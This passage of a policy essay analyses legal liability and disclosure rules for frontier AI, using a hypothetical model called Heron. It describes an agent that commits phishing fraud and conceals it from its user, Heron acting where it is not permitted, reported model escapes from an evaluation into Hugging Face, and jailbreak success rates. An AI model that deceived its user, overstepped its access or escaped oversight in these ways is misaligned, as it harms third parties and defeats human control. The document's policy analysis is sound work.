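For every claim described here, the plaintiff must show an injury and prove that the defendant's conduct or product caused it. Causation can be very hard to prove with AI. The claims differ in what else the plaintiff has to show.

| Claim | What the plaintiff must also prove | Evidence the hospital patient would need |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer owed a duty of care and left out a reasonable precaution | Records of Heron's safeguards; experts on what other developers do |
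| Design defect | In many US states, a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk | A safer version of Heron, or good grounds for thinking one was feasible |
| Strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity | The activity is very risky even when done carefully, and is not in common usage | Expert evidence and accident records about frontier models in general |
| Strict liability under a special statute | The model and the harm are of the kind the statute covers | The model's classification and the type or size of the loss |

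In a negligence case, the precaution is usually the hardest thing to prove. The patient has to name something the developer should have done and show that it would have prevented the injury. *Untaken Precautions* (1989), by the legal scholar Mark Grady, describes how the plaintiff chooses an omitted precaution and the court asks whether its benefits would have exceeded its burden. Judge Learned Hand expressed this test as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is negligent if *B < PL*, where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the accident and *L* the loss. For a precaution that only reduces the risk, *P* is the reduction in that probability.

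Suppose the patient argues that the developer should have checked the identity of every customer who used Heron for security work. If the checks would have cost $2 million and cut the chance of a $100 million attack from 5% to 2%, they would have reduced expected harm by $3 million, so omitting them was negligent. If they would have cut the chance only to 4%, the reduction would have been $1 million, less than the checks cost, and the claim fails. The patient's case therefore depends on a few percentage points of risk, and the records that might show how much the checks would have reduced it belong to the developer.

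Weil expects courts in such cases to check whether an AI company used well-established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built such a model at all. Similarly, when an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, speeding or texting. They don't ask whether the trip was worth the risk, or whether the driver should have bought a lighter car.

That may underrate the courts a little. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about tugboats without working radios, Judge Hand held that a whole industry can be careless, so following common practice is no complete defence. But radios were cheap and already on sale. If nobody has yet invented the technique that would have stopped Heron, the patient cannot name a precaution that should have been taken. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne raises a similar doubt about AI agents, which carry out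 tasks with little supervision. Hawthorne questions whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot remove the danger to outsiders.

Product liability concentrates on the product instead of the maker's behaviour, but it doesn't avoid the problem in states that require a reasonable alternative design. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) explains that US law recognises defects in design, in manufacturing and in warnings. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a cracked bottle, but every copy of Heron is the same. A better warning to customers would hardly have stopped the gang. The claim would therefore have to rest on a design defect, and the alternative design that the claimant must show in those states is the same missing precaution.

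Legislators could make the design claim easier to bring. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would make developers liable for defective design and failure to warn, among other product claims, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, drafted a model state bill that lists factors for courts to use in judging whether a frontier model is defective, including its human control mechanisms, its safety and security protocols and the rigour of testing before release. The revised EU Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, allows a court to presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* finds a wider trend of reforms and scholarly proposals that shift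 parts of the burden of proof onto developers.

Under strict liability, an injured person doesn't have to identify a precaution that the defendant should have taken. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of injuries from a neighbour's tiger and from someone else's dynamite. A person hit by flying rubble can recover without knowing how the blasting could have been done more safely. It is the blaster who has to consider how to blast more safely and whether to blast at all. As Shavell pointed out in 1980, strict liability in general makes people consider how much of a risky activity to do as well as how carefully to do it.

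A plaintiff must first persuade a judge that developing frontier models is abnormally dangerous, like using dynamite. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law that many US courts follow, the activity must carry a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, Keith Porcaro (2026) argues that advanced AI already qualifies. Porcaro cites the break-ins by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 as evidence that some risk to digital infrastructure will remain whatever developers do.

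A developer could reasonably reply that frontier AI is in common use even though only a few companies train the models. Few companies supply electricity either, but the *Restatement* treats power lines as common because they reach most homes, and more than a billion people use AI. A court could go either way, and its decision would depend on evidence about the danger of frontier models as a group. That evidence would be a kind of forecast, but a court that accepted it once would not normally make later victims prove it again.

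A statute could settle the matter without a court ruling. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute would impose strict liability on frontier developers for catastrophic harm, without requiring victims to prove negligence, a defect or the absence of human control. Developers could not use contracts to shift this liability to other companies, and victims would have six years from discovering the injury to sue.

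One objection to strict liability is that a developer must pay for all the harm its model does but may collect only part of the benefit. If Heron helps volunteers repair free software that thousands of hospitals use, the hospitals gain but the developer may earn almost nothing. Making the developer pay for every attack could keep a useful model off the market. Weil answers that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, companies will still have strong reasons to invest in it after paying for its harms. This answer is more convincing for a profitable business model than for free software tools.

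### When the model does the wrong thing by itself

Weil helped design a 2025 Rhode Island bill, SB 358, to deal with a narrower gap. For example, a user might tell an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent might decide that the easiest way is to send phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or bank details, and steal the victims' identities. It might also hide the fraud, so that even a careful user would neither prevent nor notice it.

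The user has done nothing wrong, and the developer may have used every safety technique it knew of. Weil writes that under existing Rhode Island law, the victims would have to prove that the developer left out a specific precaution that would have prevented their losses, which may be impossible. The rule for dynamite is not much help either, because it covers physical harm and these victims have lost money.

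Under SB 358, victims would have to show that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human had done it. They would also have to show that neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. If they showed both, the model's developer would be liable.

This should be fairly easy for the emails, because a person who sent them would plainly be committing fraud. However, fraud normally requires the wrongdoer to know that a statement is false, and many people doubt that an AI system knows anything. The bill addresses this with a rebuttable presumption, a conclusion the court accepts unless the other side disproves it. If a jury would infer from the emails that a human sender knew they were false, it should infer the same about the agent.

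Showing that the user is innocent could be harder. The victims need a record of what the user typed, which the user or the developer has. If the record shows that the user intended fraud, the victims can sue the user. They risk being unable to prove either innocence or intent only if the record is missing or ambiguous.

SB 358 would not help the patient in the hospital. The developer would not be liable under the bill because the gang that used Heron meant to attack, so the patient would still have to prove negligence or a defect. Rules about rogue agents and rules about criminal misuse cover different harms, though the political debate often treats them as one problem.

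The draft SAFE AI Act contains a similar federal rule. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford, it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This should help the phishing victims but probably not the patient. A court would have to compare what the people involved asked for with what the model did, which is much easier than working out how an engineer should have prevented the action. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs describes the act as "a floor – not a ceiling", so a state could adopt stronger protections.

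Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had already put forward draft legislation, the CLAIM Act, on October 7, 2026. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the draft is meant to clarify when developers are liable for harm done by their agents and would make it easier for third parties to sue. Like SB 358, it focuses on people who were neither the developer's customers nor its partners. The senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a framework for catastrophic AI risks on the same day, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

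A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, covers a narrower type of harm but carries a heavier penalty. It would make both the developers and the operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Criminal cases ordinarily require proof beyond reasonable doubt, a much higher standard than a victim suing for compensation has to meet.

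None of these federal proposals is law. Democrats won control of both chambers in the November elections. They are preparing bills on company liability for the new Congress in January, according to a Reuters report relayed in EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

### Charging for a catastrophe that has not happened

Strict liability still does too little to deter disasters that no company could pay for, and the worst of them might leave no working court to hear a claim. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters of this kind.

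Weil proposes charging for the danger when a smaller accident reveals it. A court would add punitive damages to the victim's compensation. US courts normally award these damages to punish malice or recklessness. Weil would allow them without either, because they would be meant to "pull forward" the expected cost of a catastrophe into a case where a court can still collect.

Weil would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective measures against the harm that occurred would also have reduced the uninsurable risk, meaning the risk of a disaster too large for anyone to cover.

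Suppose Heron, working as an agent for an ordinary customer, operates where it isn't allowed to and shuts down a power company's billing system, causing $20 million in damage. The court hears evidence that the same fault could have caused far worse harm, and finds that when the developer released Heron there was a one-in-100,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is $10 trillion divided by 100,000, or $100 million.

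The developer will not face a lawsuit every time it takes such a risk. If a release like this has a 10% chance of causing an accident that a court can deal with, the developer will pay damages for only about one such release in ten. Those damages must therefore be $1 billion, so that the developer pays an average of $100 million per release, which equals the expected harm.

This simplified version is *D = cH/p*, where *D* is the award, *c* the chance of the catastrophe, *H* its cost and *p* the chance of an accident the court can compensate. It assumes that a precaution against small accidents protects equally well against large ones, which may be false. A developer might find a cheap way to stop Heron from causing embarrassing failures while leaving the deeper fault in place. Weil concedes this and calls it a "Goodhart problem", after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a measure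 tends to become unreliable once people make it a target. Liability could give companies a strong reason to prevent the small accidents that serve as warnings without doing much to prevent the catastrophe.

He answers, in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, by giving heavy weight to the elasticity between the two risks. Elasticity, *e*, is the percentage fall in the risk of catastrophe that comes with a 1% fall in the risk of the smaller accident. In the simplified version, the award becomes *D = e × cH/p*. If the two risks fall by the same percentage, *e* is 1 and Heron's developer pays $1 billion. If a 10% cut in the risk of small accidents brings only a 2% cut in the risk of catastrophe, *e* is 0.2 and the award is $200 million. If the two risks are unrelated, the developer pays no punitive damages. Under this formula, a small extra precaution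 reduces the developer's expected damages by as much as it reduces the expected harm to everyone else from catastrophe. The developer also gains little from hiding a symptom, because accidents only weakly related to catastrophe lead to small awards.

All of this depends on numbers that no one can observe. The right award in the first calculation is $10 billion if the true chance of catastrophe is one in 10,000, but $100 million if it is one in a million. A tenfold error in the estimate changes the award tenfold, and experts' estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe differ by more than that. No one can tell from the accident whether its probability was 10% or 1%, and the elasticity is a third number that has to be estimated.

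A court that awarded damages in this way would therefore need forecasts, as a licensing authority does. It would have to use the same capability evaluations and safeguard tests to estimate the risk of a disaster that nobody has seen. The court would at least have a real accident to investigate, with logs and a fault that engineers could try to reproduce. It would also need forecasts only for models that had already hurt someone, whereas a licensing authority needs one for every application. Weil has called on technical safety researchers to help courts make these estimates.

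Large errors in damages awards might also matter less than they seem to. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued in *Accuracy in the Assessment of Damages* (1996) that precise awards improve behaviour only to the extent that injurers can predict the harm when they choose their precautions. If courts guess ten times too high in some cases and too low in others, developers will respond to the average they expect. But if courts usually err in the same direction, because juries are frightened of AI or refuse to take catastrophe seriously, every developer faces the wrong incentive.

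The law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell*, a 2003 case about an insurer's treatment of a customer, the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution. A $1 billion punitive award on top of $20 million in compensation would be 50 times the compensation. The developer would also need $1 billion to pay it, so Weil's wider plan includes compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

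In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of the 2024 paper, Weil describes his proposals as much more controversial than his account of existing law. He adds that most objections come from people who doubt that AI poses a catastrophic risk or that the proposals could pass. The doubts about risk are a problem for his argument, because the first advantage he claims for liability is that it works without agreement about the risk. Ordinary compensation does work without that agreement, but punitive damages for a catastrophe that never happened require a judge and jury to take a position on the disputed risk.

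### Frazier's objections

Kevin Frazier, a fellow in AI innovation and law at the University of Texas, argued in 2025 for a ten-year federal moratorium on state AI regulation. According to Weil, Frazier thinks that norms about AI are too new for courts to rely on existing tort law, and that judges and state governments lack the technical expertise to apply liability consistently. Frazier also fears that conflicting state rules would stifle innovation and disadvantage smaller developers.

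Weil agrees that governments have limited expertise, but takes this as a reason to prefer liability. A regulator has to know which precautions work to write safety rules. Under strict liability, the company decides which precautions to take and pays for the harm if it is wrong, so the court doesn't need that knowledge.

On conflicting state rules, Weil points out that the basic elements of negligence are much the same in every state. He argues that strict liability avoids the problem entirely because it doesn't prescribe how developers must act. If Rhode Island passed SB 358 and Massachusetts did not, a phishing victim in Providence might receive compensation while a victim of the same email in Boston got nothing. That would be unfair to the victim in Boston, but the developer would only face a higher expected bill in Rhode Island and would not have to build two versions of its model.

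Weil's claim is still slightly overstated. States could disagree about which models a law covers, which losses count and how long a victim has to sue, and a national company would need lawyers to keep track of the differences. Frazier's concern for small developers is also partly justified, although it applies at least as much to other kinds of regulation. Filling in 50 sets of forms costs a small company nearly as much as a large one. Liability costs little until the model hurts someone, but a single judgment could then put a small company out of business.

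Weil accepts that there is a case for a single federal liability law, and objects mainly to blocking state rules without replacing them. The Senate removed the moratorium from its budget bill in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1.

The objection about expertise is much stronger against punitive damages for catastrophic risk. Since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), federal judges have had to check that an expert's method is reliable before a jury hears the result. They consider whether the method has been tested, how often it goes wrong and whether other specialists accept it. An engineer who reproduces the fault that sent Heron into the power company's system could probably meet that standard. An expert who puts the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe at one in 100,000 has no record of past catastrophes to test the method against, so a judge might exclude the estimate.

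## The case for disclosure first

Licensing and the more ambitious kinds of liability both need forecasts that nobody can yet make well. One response is to wait for good evidence of harm before regulating AI, because rules based on guesswork may burden safe models and miss dangerous ones. Supporters of disclosure agree that evidence is scarce, but they want the law to make companies supply it.

### Newsom's veto and a reply

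The argument about waiting was most intense over SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that California's legislature passed in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a written safety plan, yearly outside audits and a way to shut the model down completely. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. CSIS notes that the bill also placed duties on companies that supply computing power, and that the shutdown requirement was one of its most controversial parts.

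Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that a small, specialised model might be as dangerous as an expensive one, so a law aimed at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. He wanted rules informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", roughly evidence of what AI can do and how fast that is changing. He also wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, so he was not asking for proof of harm. But he didn't say how much evidence would be enough, and someone who opposed every rule could make the same request.

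Waiting to legislate is sometimes right. In the 1970s many biologists feared that moving genes between organisms would create new diseases. The US National Institutes of Health issued strict laboratory guidelines in 1976, then relaxed them as experiments continued without the accidents people had feared. A statute based on the same fears would have been harder to relax.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reply that requiring strong evidence before regulating favours doing nothing. AI companies hold much of the relevant evidence and decide what to study and publish. Heron's developer might have logs of hundreds of criminals trying to attack hospitals, while a legislator sees no published proof of a problem. The paper compares this with the debates over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, when calls for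 better evidence helped industries delay regulation.

Tobacco is an example chosen with hindsight, and gene splicing is a counterexample. The tobacco comparison doesn't show that a legislature should restrict a model on thin evidence, but it does show a problem with requiring strong evidence before making companies reveal any. Casper and colleagues emphasize this problem, arguing that regulation should first aim to help people find and study the risks.

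### Requiring what can be justified now

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he also commissioned a group of experts to advise on what should replace it. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, released in June 2025, recommended that developers publish more about their safety practices and report accidents, that outside experts evaluate models, and that the law protect employees who raise concerns. It also argued that past harm is not the only valid evidence, since people can know that a nuclear weapon would do great damage without watching one explode.

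Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made a similar case in *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, published in *Science* in 2025. They argued that policy should help generate evidence as well as respond to it, through testing before release, monitoring afterwards and legal protection for outside researchers. Several of them had also worked on the California report, so the two endorsements are not really independent.

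Their reasoning works even for a legislator who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely. Suppose a state estimates a 20% chance that models like Heron will cause $1 billion of harm over the next year and an 80% chance that they will cause none. A strict rule would prevent all the harm but cost $300 million in lost benefits. Without more information, the state should not adopt the rule, because it would prevent only $200 million of harm on average. If developers' reports showed which case was true, the state could adopt the rule only when it was needed. That would reduce the average loss from $200 million to $60 million, so the reports would be worth $140 million, probably much more than they cost to write.

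The value of the reports depends on how much of the harm happens before the state can read them and act. If half of it did, the average loss would rise to $160 million and the reports would be worth only $40 million. Disclosure therefore works best against dangers that first appear in small accidents and does little against a disaster that comes without warning.

Publishing information can also change behaviour directly. After the chemical disaster at Bhopal in India, a 1986 US law required factories to publish how much of each listed toxic chemical they released. It set no limit on those releases, yet the reported total fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999. The figures were largely the factories' own estimates, so some of the fall may reflect changes in how they estimated releases rather than actual reductions.

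### What three states require

A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed its successor, SB 53. New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025 and Illinois's SB 315 in 2026. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, groups the three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of the three laws requires a developer to get approval for a release.

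All three cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and put heavier duties on developers with high revenue, which in California means more than $500 million a year. A large developer has to publish a safety framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risks, what it does about them and how it protects its model weights. California defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. When the developer releases a new model, it also has to publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments. Large developers must send California summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

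The main differences appear in CSIS's comparison and in *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |
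| Outside audit | Optional; the developer must say whether it used outside evaluators | Optional, with the same duty to say so | Compulsory for large developers |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Filings on ownership | No | Yes | Yes |

California shortens its deadline to 24 hours if an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Audit requirements have been the hardest part to pass. CSIS reports that the first version of the RAISE Act required audits, but New York's legislators dropped the requirement because of fierce opposition. California's legislators added one to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote.

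Under SB 53, California's attorney general can act against a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, as well as for a missing or late document. The attorney general can therefore compare what the company promised with what it did. However, a developer can reduce its risk of a violation by promising less. The penalties are also small for companies of this size, since $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

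### The FRONTIER Act in July and December

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who later drafted the CLAIM Act, introduced a federal version on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists two more sponsors from each party. They introduced the bill just after an AI system escaped from its developer's testing environment. Erin Houchin, one of the Republican sponsors, said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Trahan that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

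The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has three levels of duty:

- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report for each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework, register with the government and hire an auditor every year.
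- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it must also retain a licensed independent verification organization, which reports at least every six months.

A new under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, which would partly address the problem of developers promising too little. Penalties would be up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation, so a developer that filed a report 90 days late could face $90 million in penalties.

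The yearly auditor would check whether a developer has substantially followed its own framework, which mostly requires records. The verification organization would have to judge whether the framework is good enough, which the bill defines as ensuring that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. For Heron, this would mean comparing the value of repaired software with the chance of a disastrous attack. A licensing authority would have to make the same forecast, so at its top level the July bill requires much more evidence than an ordinary disclosure law.

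The bill requires the under secretary to consider more efficient algorithms when reviewing its computing threshold, but allows only increases. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because they let a developer build an equally capable model with fewer operations. A dangerous model could therefore fall outside the law if its developer trained it efficiently enough to stay below the threshold.

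The July text would also have displaced state law on these subjects. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the laws to be displaced. The bill would have replaced Illinois's audit requirement with a federal one and required California developers to report more incidents. But states could no longer have tried stricter rules of this kind.

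Trahan's later revision drops that feature. Hashim and colleagues wrote on December 4 that none of the three main federal bills, including the revised FRONTIER Act, would displace stronger state laws. The revision still relies on verification organizations. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor, although Trahan has said they are still talking. The thresholds, deadlines and penalties given here come from the July text, which also included a power to halt a model in an emergency.

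### Which incidents count

An incident-reporting law produces evidence only about the incidents its definition covers. The Institute for Security and Technology cites a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years later, the definition of an incident serious enough to report was still not settled.

SB 53 did not cover the first incident that tested it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wiener called the law's failure to cover the break-in a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under SB 53, loss of control over a model or theft of its weights is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI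 asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

The July FRONTIER text removes the injury condition from both. Loss of control would be enough, so the Hugging Face break-in would probably count. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", and a developer might argue that it never lost control of a model it could still switch off.

Neither law would clearly cover the hospital attack in the Heron example. The gang used Heron deliberately, so the developer had not lost control of it in the usual sense, and one injured patient is far below the threshold of 50. The event that did the most harm to a person would go unreported unless the developer chose to report it.

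The EU has a broader duty in some ways. Its AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. CSIS notes that the EU's computing threshold is lower than those in the US bills and that officials can also designate smaller models. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for a first report, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

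An event is a serious incident under the Act if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The patient's injury would probably qualify if the developer learned that Heron was involved.

But suppose Heron, acting on its own, puts a malicious package into a public library of free software. Thousands of programs could have downloaded it, but volunteers remove it within an hour and nobody is harmed. The definition requires harm, so this is arguably not a serious incident, even though it reveals more about Heron's behaviour than many accidents would. If Heron did it during testing, the developer could also point out that the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. The code of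 practice lists serious cybersecurity breaches separately, so a company that has signed it might report the event anyway.

The harm requirement keeps out trivial reports, but it also excludes near misses, which reveal dangers before they cause harm. Aviation authorities collect them for that reason. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system through which US pilots and controllers report their own mistakes, and a prompt report usually protects them from a penalty if the mistake was unintentional. An AI developer that reports a near miss may instead give a future plaintiff evidence against it.

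### What has come out so far

Outsiders can't yet judge California's incident reports, because the law exempts the reports from public records requests. Starting in 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary each year. In the meantime, a low number of reports would be hard to interpret. It could mean that models behave well, that the legal definition of an incident is narrow, or that companies aren't reporting.

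Outsiders can more easily check whether a company has met its duty to publish. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on losing control of a model. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports this as a possible breach of SB 53. Whether or not the allegation is correct, a small group was able to make it without access to the models and without proving that anyone was in danger. But only the attorney general can seek the penalty under SB 53.

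California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, accusing it of deceptive safety claims and of creating a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance is a centuries-old claim that doesn't depend on a disclosure law. But a deception claim requires public statements to compare with the facts, and disclosure laws make companies produce more of them.

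Because there has been so little enforcement, much depends on how officials apply the law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, argues that California's choices will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

Officials also have to decide how much a developer may redact. SB 53 allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the original for five years. The permitted reasons are sensible, but they apply to much of what readers most want to know. A list of the tricks that got past Heron's refusals would help the hospital's head of security judge the risk, but it would help a criminal even more. A reader of the redacted report might learn only that testers found weaknesses and the company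 addressed them.

A government can do more with unredacted documents than with redacted ones. The July FRONTIER text requires developers to send the under secretary an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions. It is less clear about audit reports, because another clause requires developers to send the under secretary the redacted version.

Even a full report may contain little information. The only incident details the July text itself requires are the date, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved a model in internal use, though the under secretary could demand more by regulation. In the Hugging Face case, those details would not explain how the models got out.

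### Whether auditors solve the problem

A developer that reports on itself may leave out bad news. An outside auditor is the obvious remedy, but how well that works depends on who chooses and pays the auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested this with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories there normally hired their own pollution auditors, who reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%.

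For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors by lot, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a reading that was over the limit, and the factories polluted less.

The July FRONTIER text includes part of this remedy. A developer may not make an auditor's pay depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. But the developer still chooses its yearly auditor, who may hope to be hired again. Verification organizations would have a stronger reason to be strict. The government must revoke an organization's licence if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the organization had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it.

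The July text entitles auditors to unredacted records, but lets developers restrict note-taking and require auditors to read documents on the premises. These limits protect secrets but make a long investigation harder. Employees could tell an auditor where to look. A June draft that preceded the bill would have protected them from retaliation for reporting violations, but the sponsors' summary of the July text lists no such protection.

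Outside audits can correct dishonest reporting much more easily than they can fill gaps in the science. The auditors in Gujarat measured particulates, which have an agreed unit, and a second person could repeat their measurements. Even an honest auditor could confirm only that Heron's developer ran 300 safeguard tests and reported them accurately, because there is no agreed way to turn those tests into the probability of a major attack.

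The federal government has meanwhile asked for audits without passing a law to require them. In September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord on independent audits and internal controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the accord as self-regulation. Avani Desai asked who would audit the auditors (Desai 2026, in *Schellman CEO*). Her company, Schellman, sells AI assessments and so stands to gain from stricter rules.

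The accord had no dates until December 3, when the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic would each hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. By the same day, they are to set up internal safety teams and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance by then. The pledges remain voluntary. Because they set no date for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, a company could meet the hiring deadline by signing a contract before any audit work is done.

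## Can tests before release predict harm after it?

An outside auditor can confirm that Heron's developer ran the tests it reported. A licensing authority also needs to know whether models that look dangerous in those tests later do more harm than models that don't. A test that predicts this has what statisticians call predictive validity. A university can measure the predictive validity of an entrance exam by checking whether students with higher marks later get better degrees. Hardly any data link frontier models' test results to later harm, so for now the case for trusting a test depends on reasoning through the steps between its score and an injury.

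### From a score to an injury

A gang can harm the hospital with Heron's help only if Heron is capable of the hacking and the gang gets that help despite the safeguards. Some gang must also want to attack hospitals and be able to do everything Heron doesn't, such as collecting a ransom without getting caught. The hospital's defences must fail too.

| Link | Tests that measure it | What they leave out |
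|---|---|---|
| Capability | Capability evaluations, including simulated networks | Tasks the testers did not think of |
| Access despite safeguards | Safeguard tests | New tricks and stolen weights |
| A willing user | None; police and intelligence agencies know most | Criminals nobody has noticed yet |
| The other steps | Uplift trials, for steps that researchers can safely imitate | Money, materials and secrecy |
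| The victim's defences | Simulated networks; practice attacks on real organisations | Most of the possible victims |

A forecast of harm multiplies estimates for all five links, so their errors multiply too. Suppose each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. If all five were off by that much in the same direction, the forecast would be wrong by a factor of 243. If the errors were independent, the forecast would typically be wrong by a factor of about 12, and a perfect capability test would reduce that only to about nine.

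Capability tests are also imperfect. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, relays these figures from OpenAI. The model's training data may have included descriptions of the older flaws. An authority that saw only one of these scores would have a poor idea of how well the model could exploit a newly discovered flaw.

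How much restricted help people get from a model depends on how hard they try to get it. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, responded to 1.5% of requests for advanced security work, while a version for approved defenders responded to 95%. But when testers used jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past refusals, Sol refused 59% of requests and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%, according to OpenAI. The tests used different requests, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but Sol's safeguards look almost complete in the first test and weak in the second.

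If every attempt to get past GPT-6 Astra's safeguards had the same independent chance of success, someone who tried five times would have a 36% chance of succeeding at least once. But real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky. A safeguard test of single requests could therefore overstate or understate the risk.

### Trials with people

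The best-known uplift trials concern biology. OpenAI and the RAND Corporation, a research institute, each published an early trial in 2024. A third trial contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, which is described in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Two more appeared in February 2026. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices worked on problems on a computer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), novices worked in a laboratory. In all five trials, the comparison group could use the internet but not AI.

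| Trial | Participants | Task | Result | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts and 50 students | Written answers about making a biological threat | With AI, accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students | Neither rise statistically significant |
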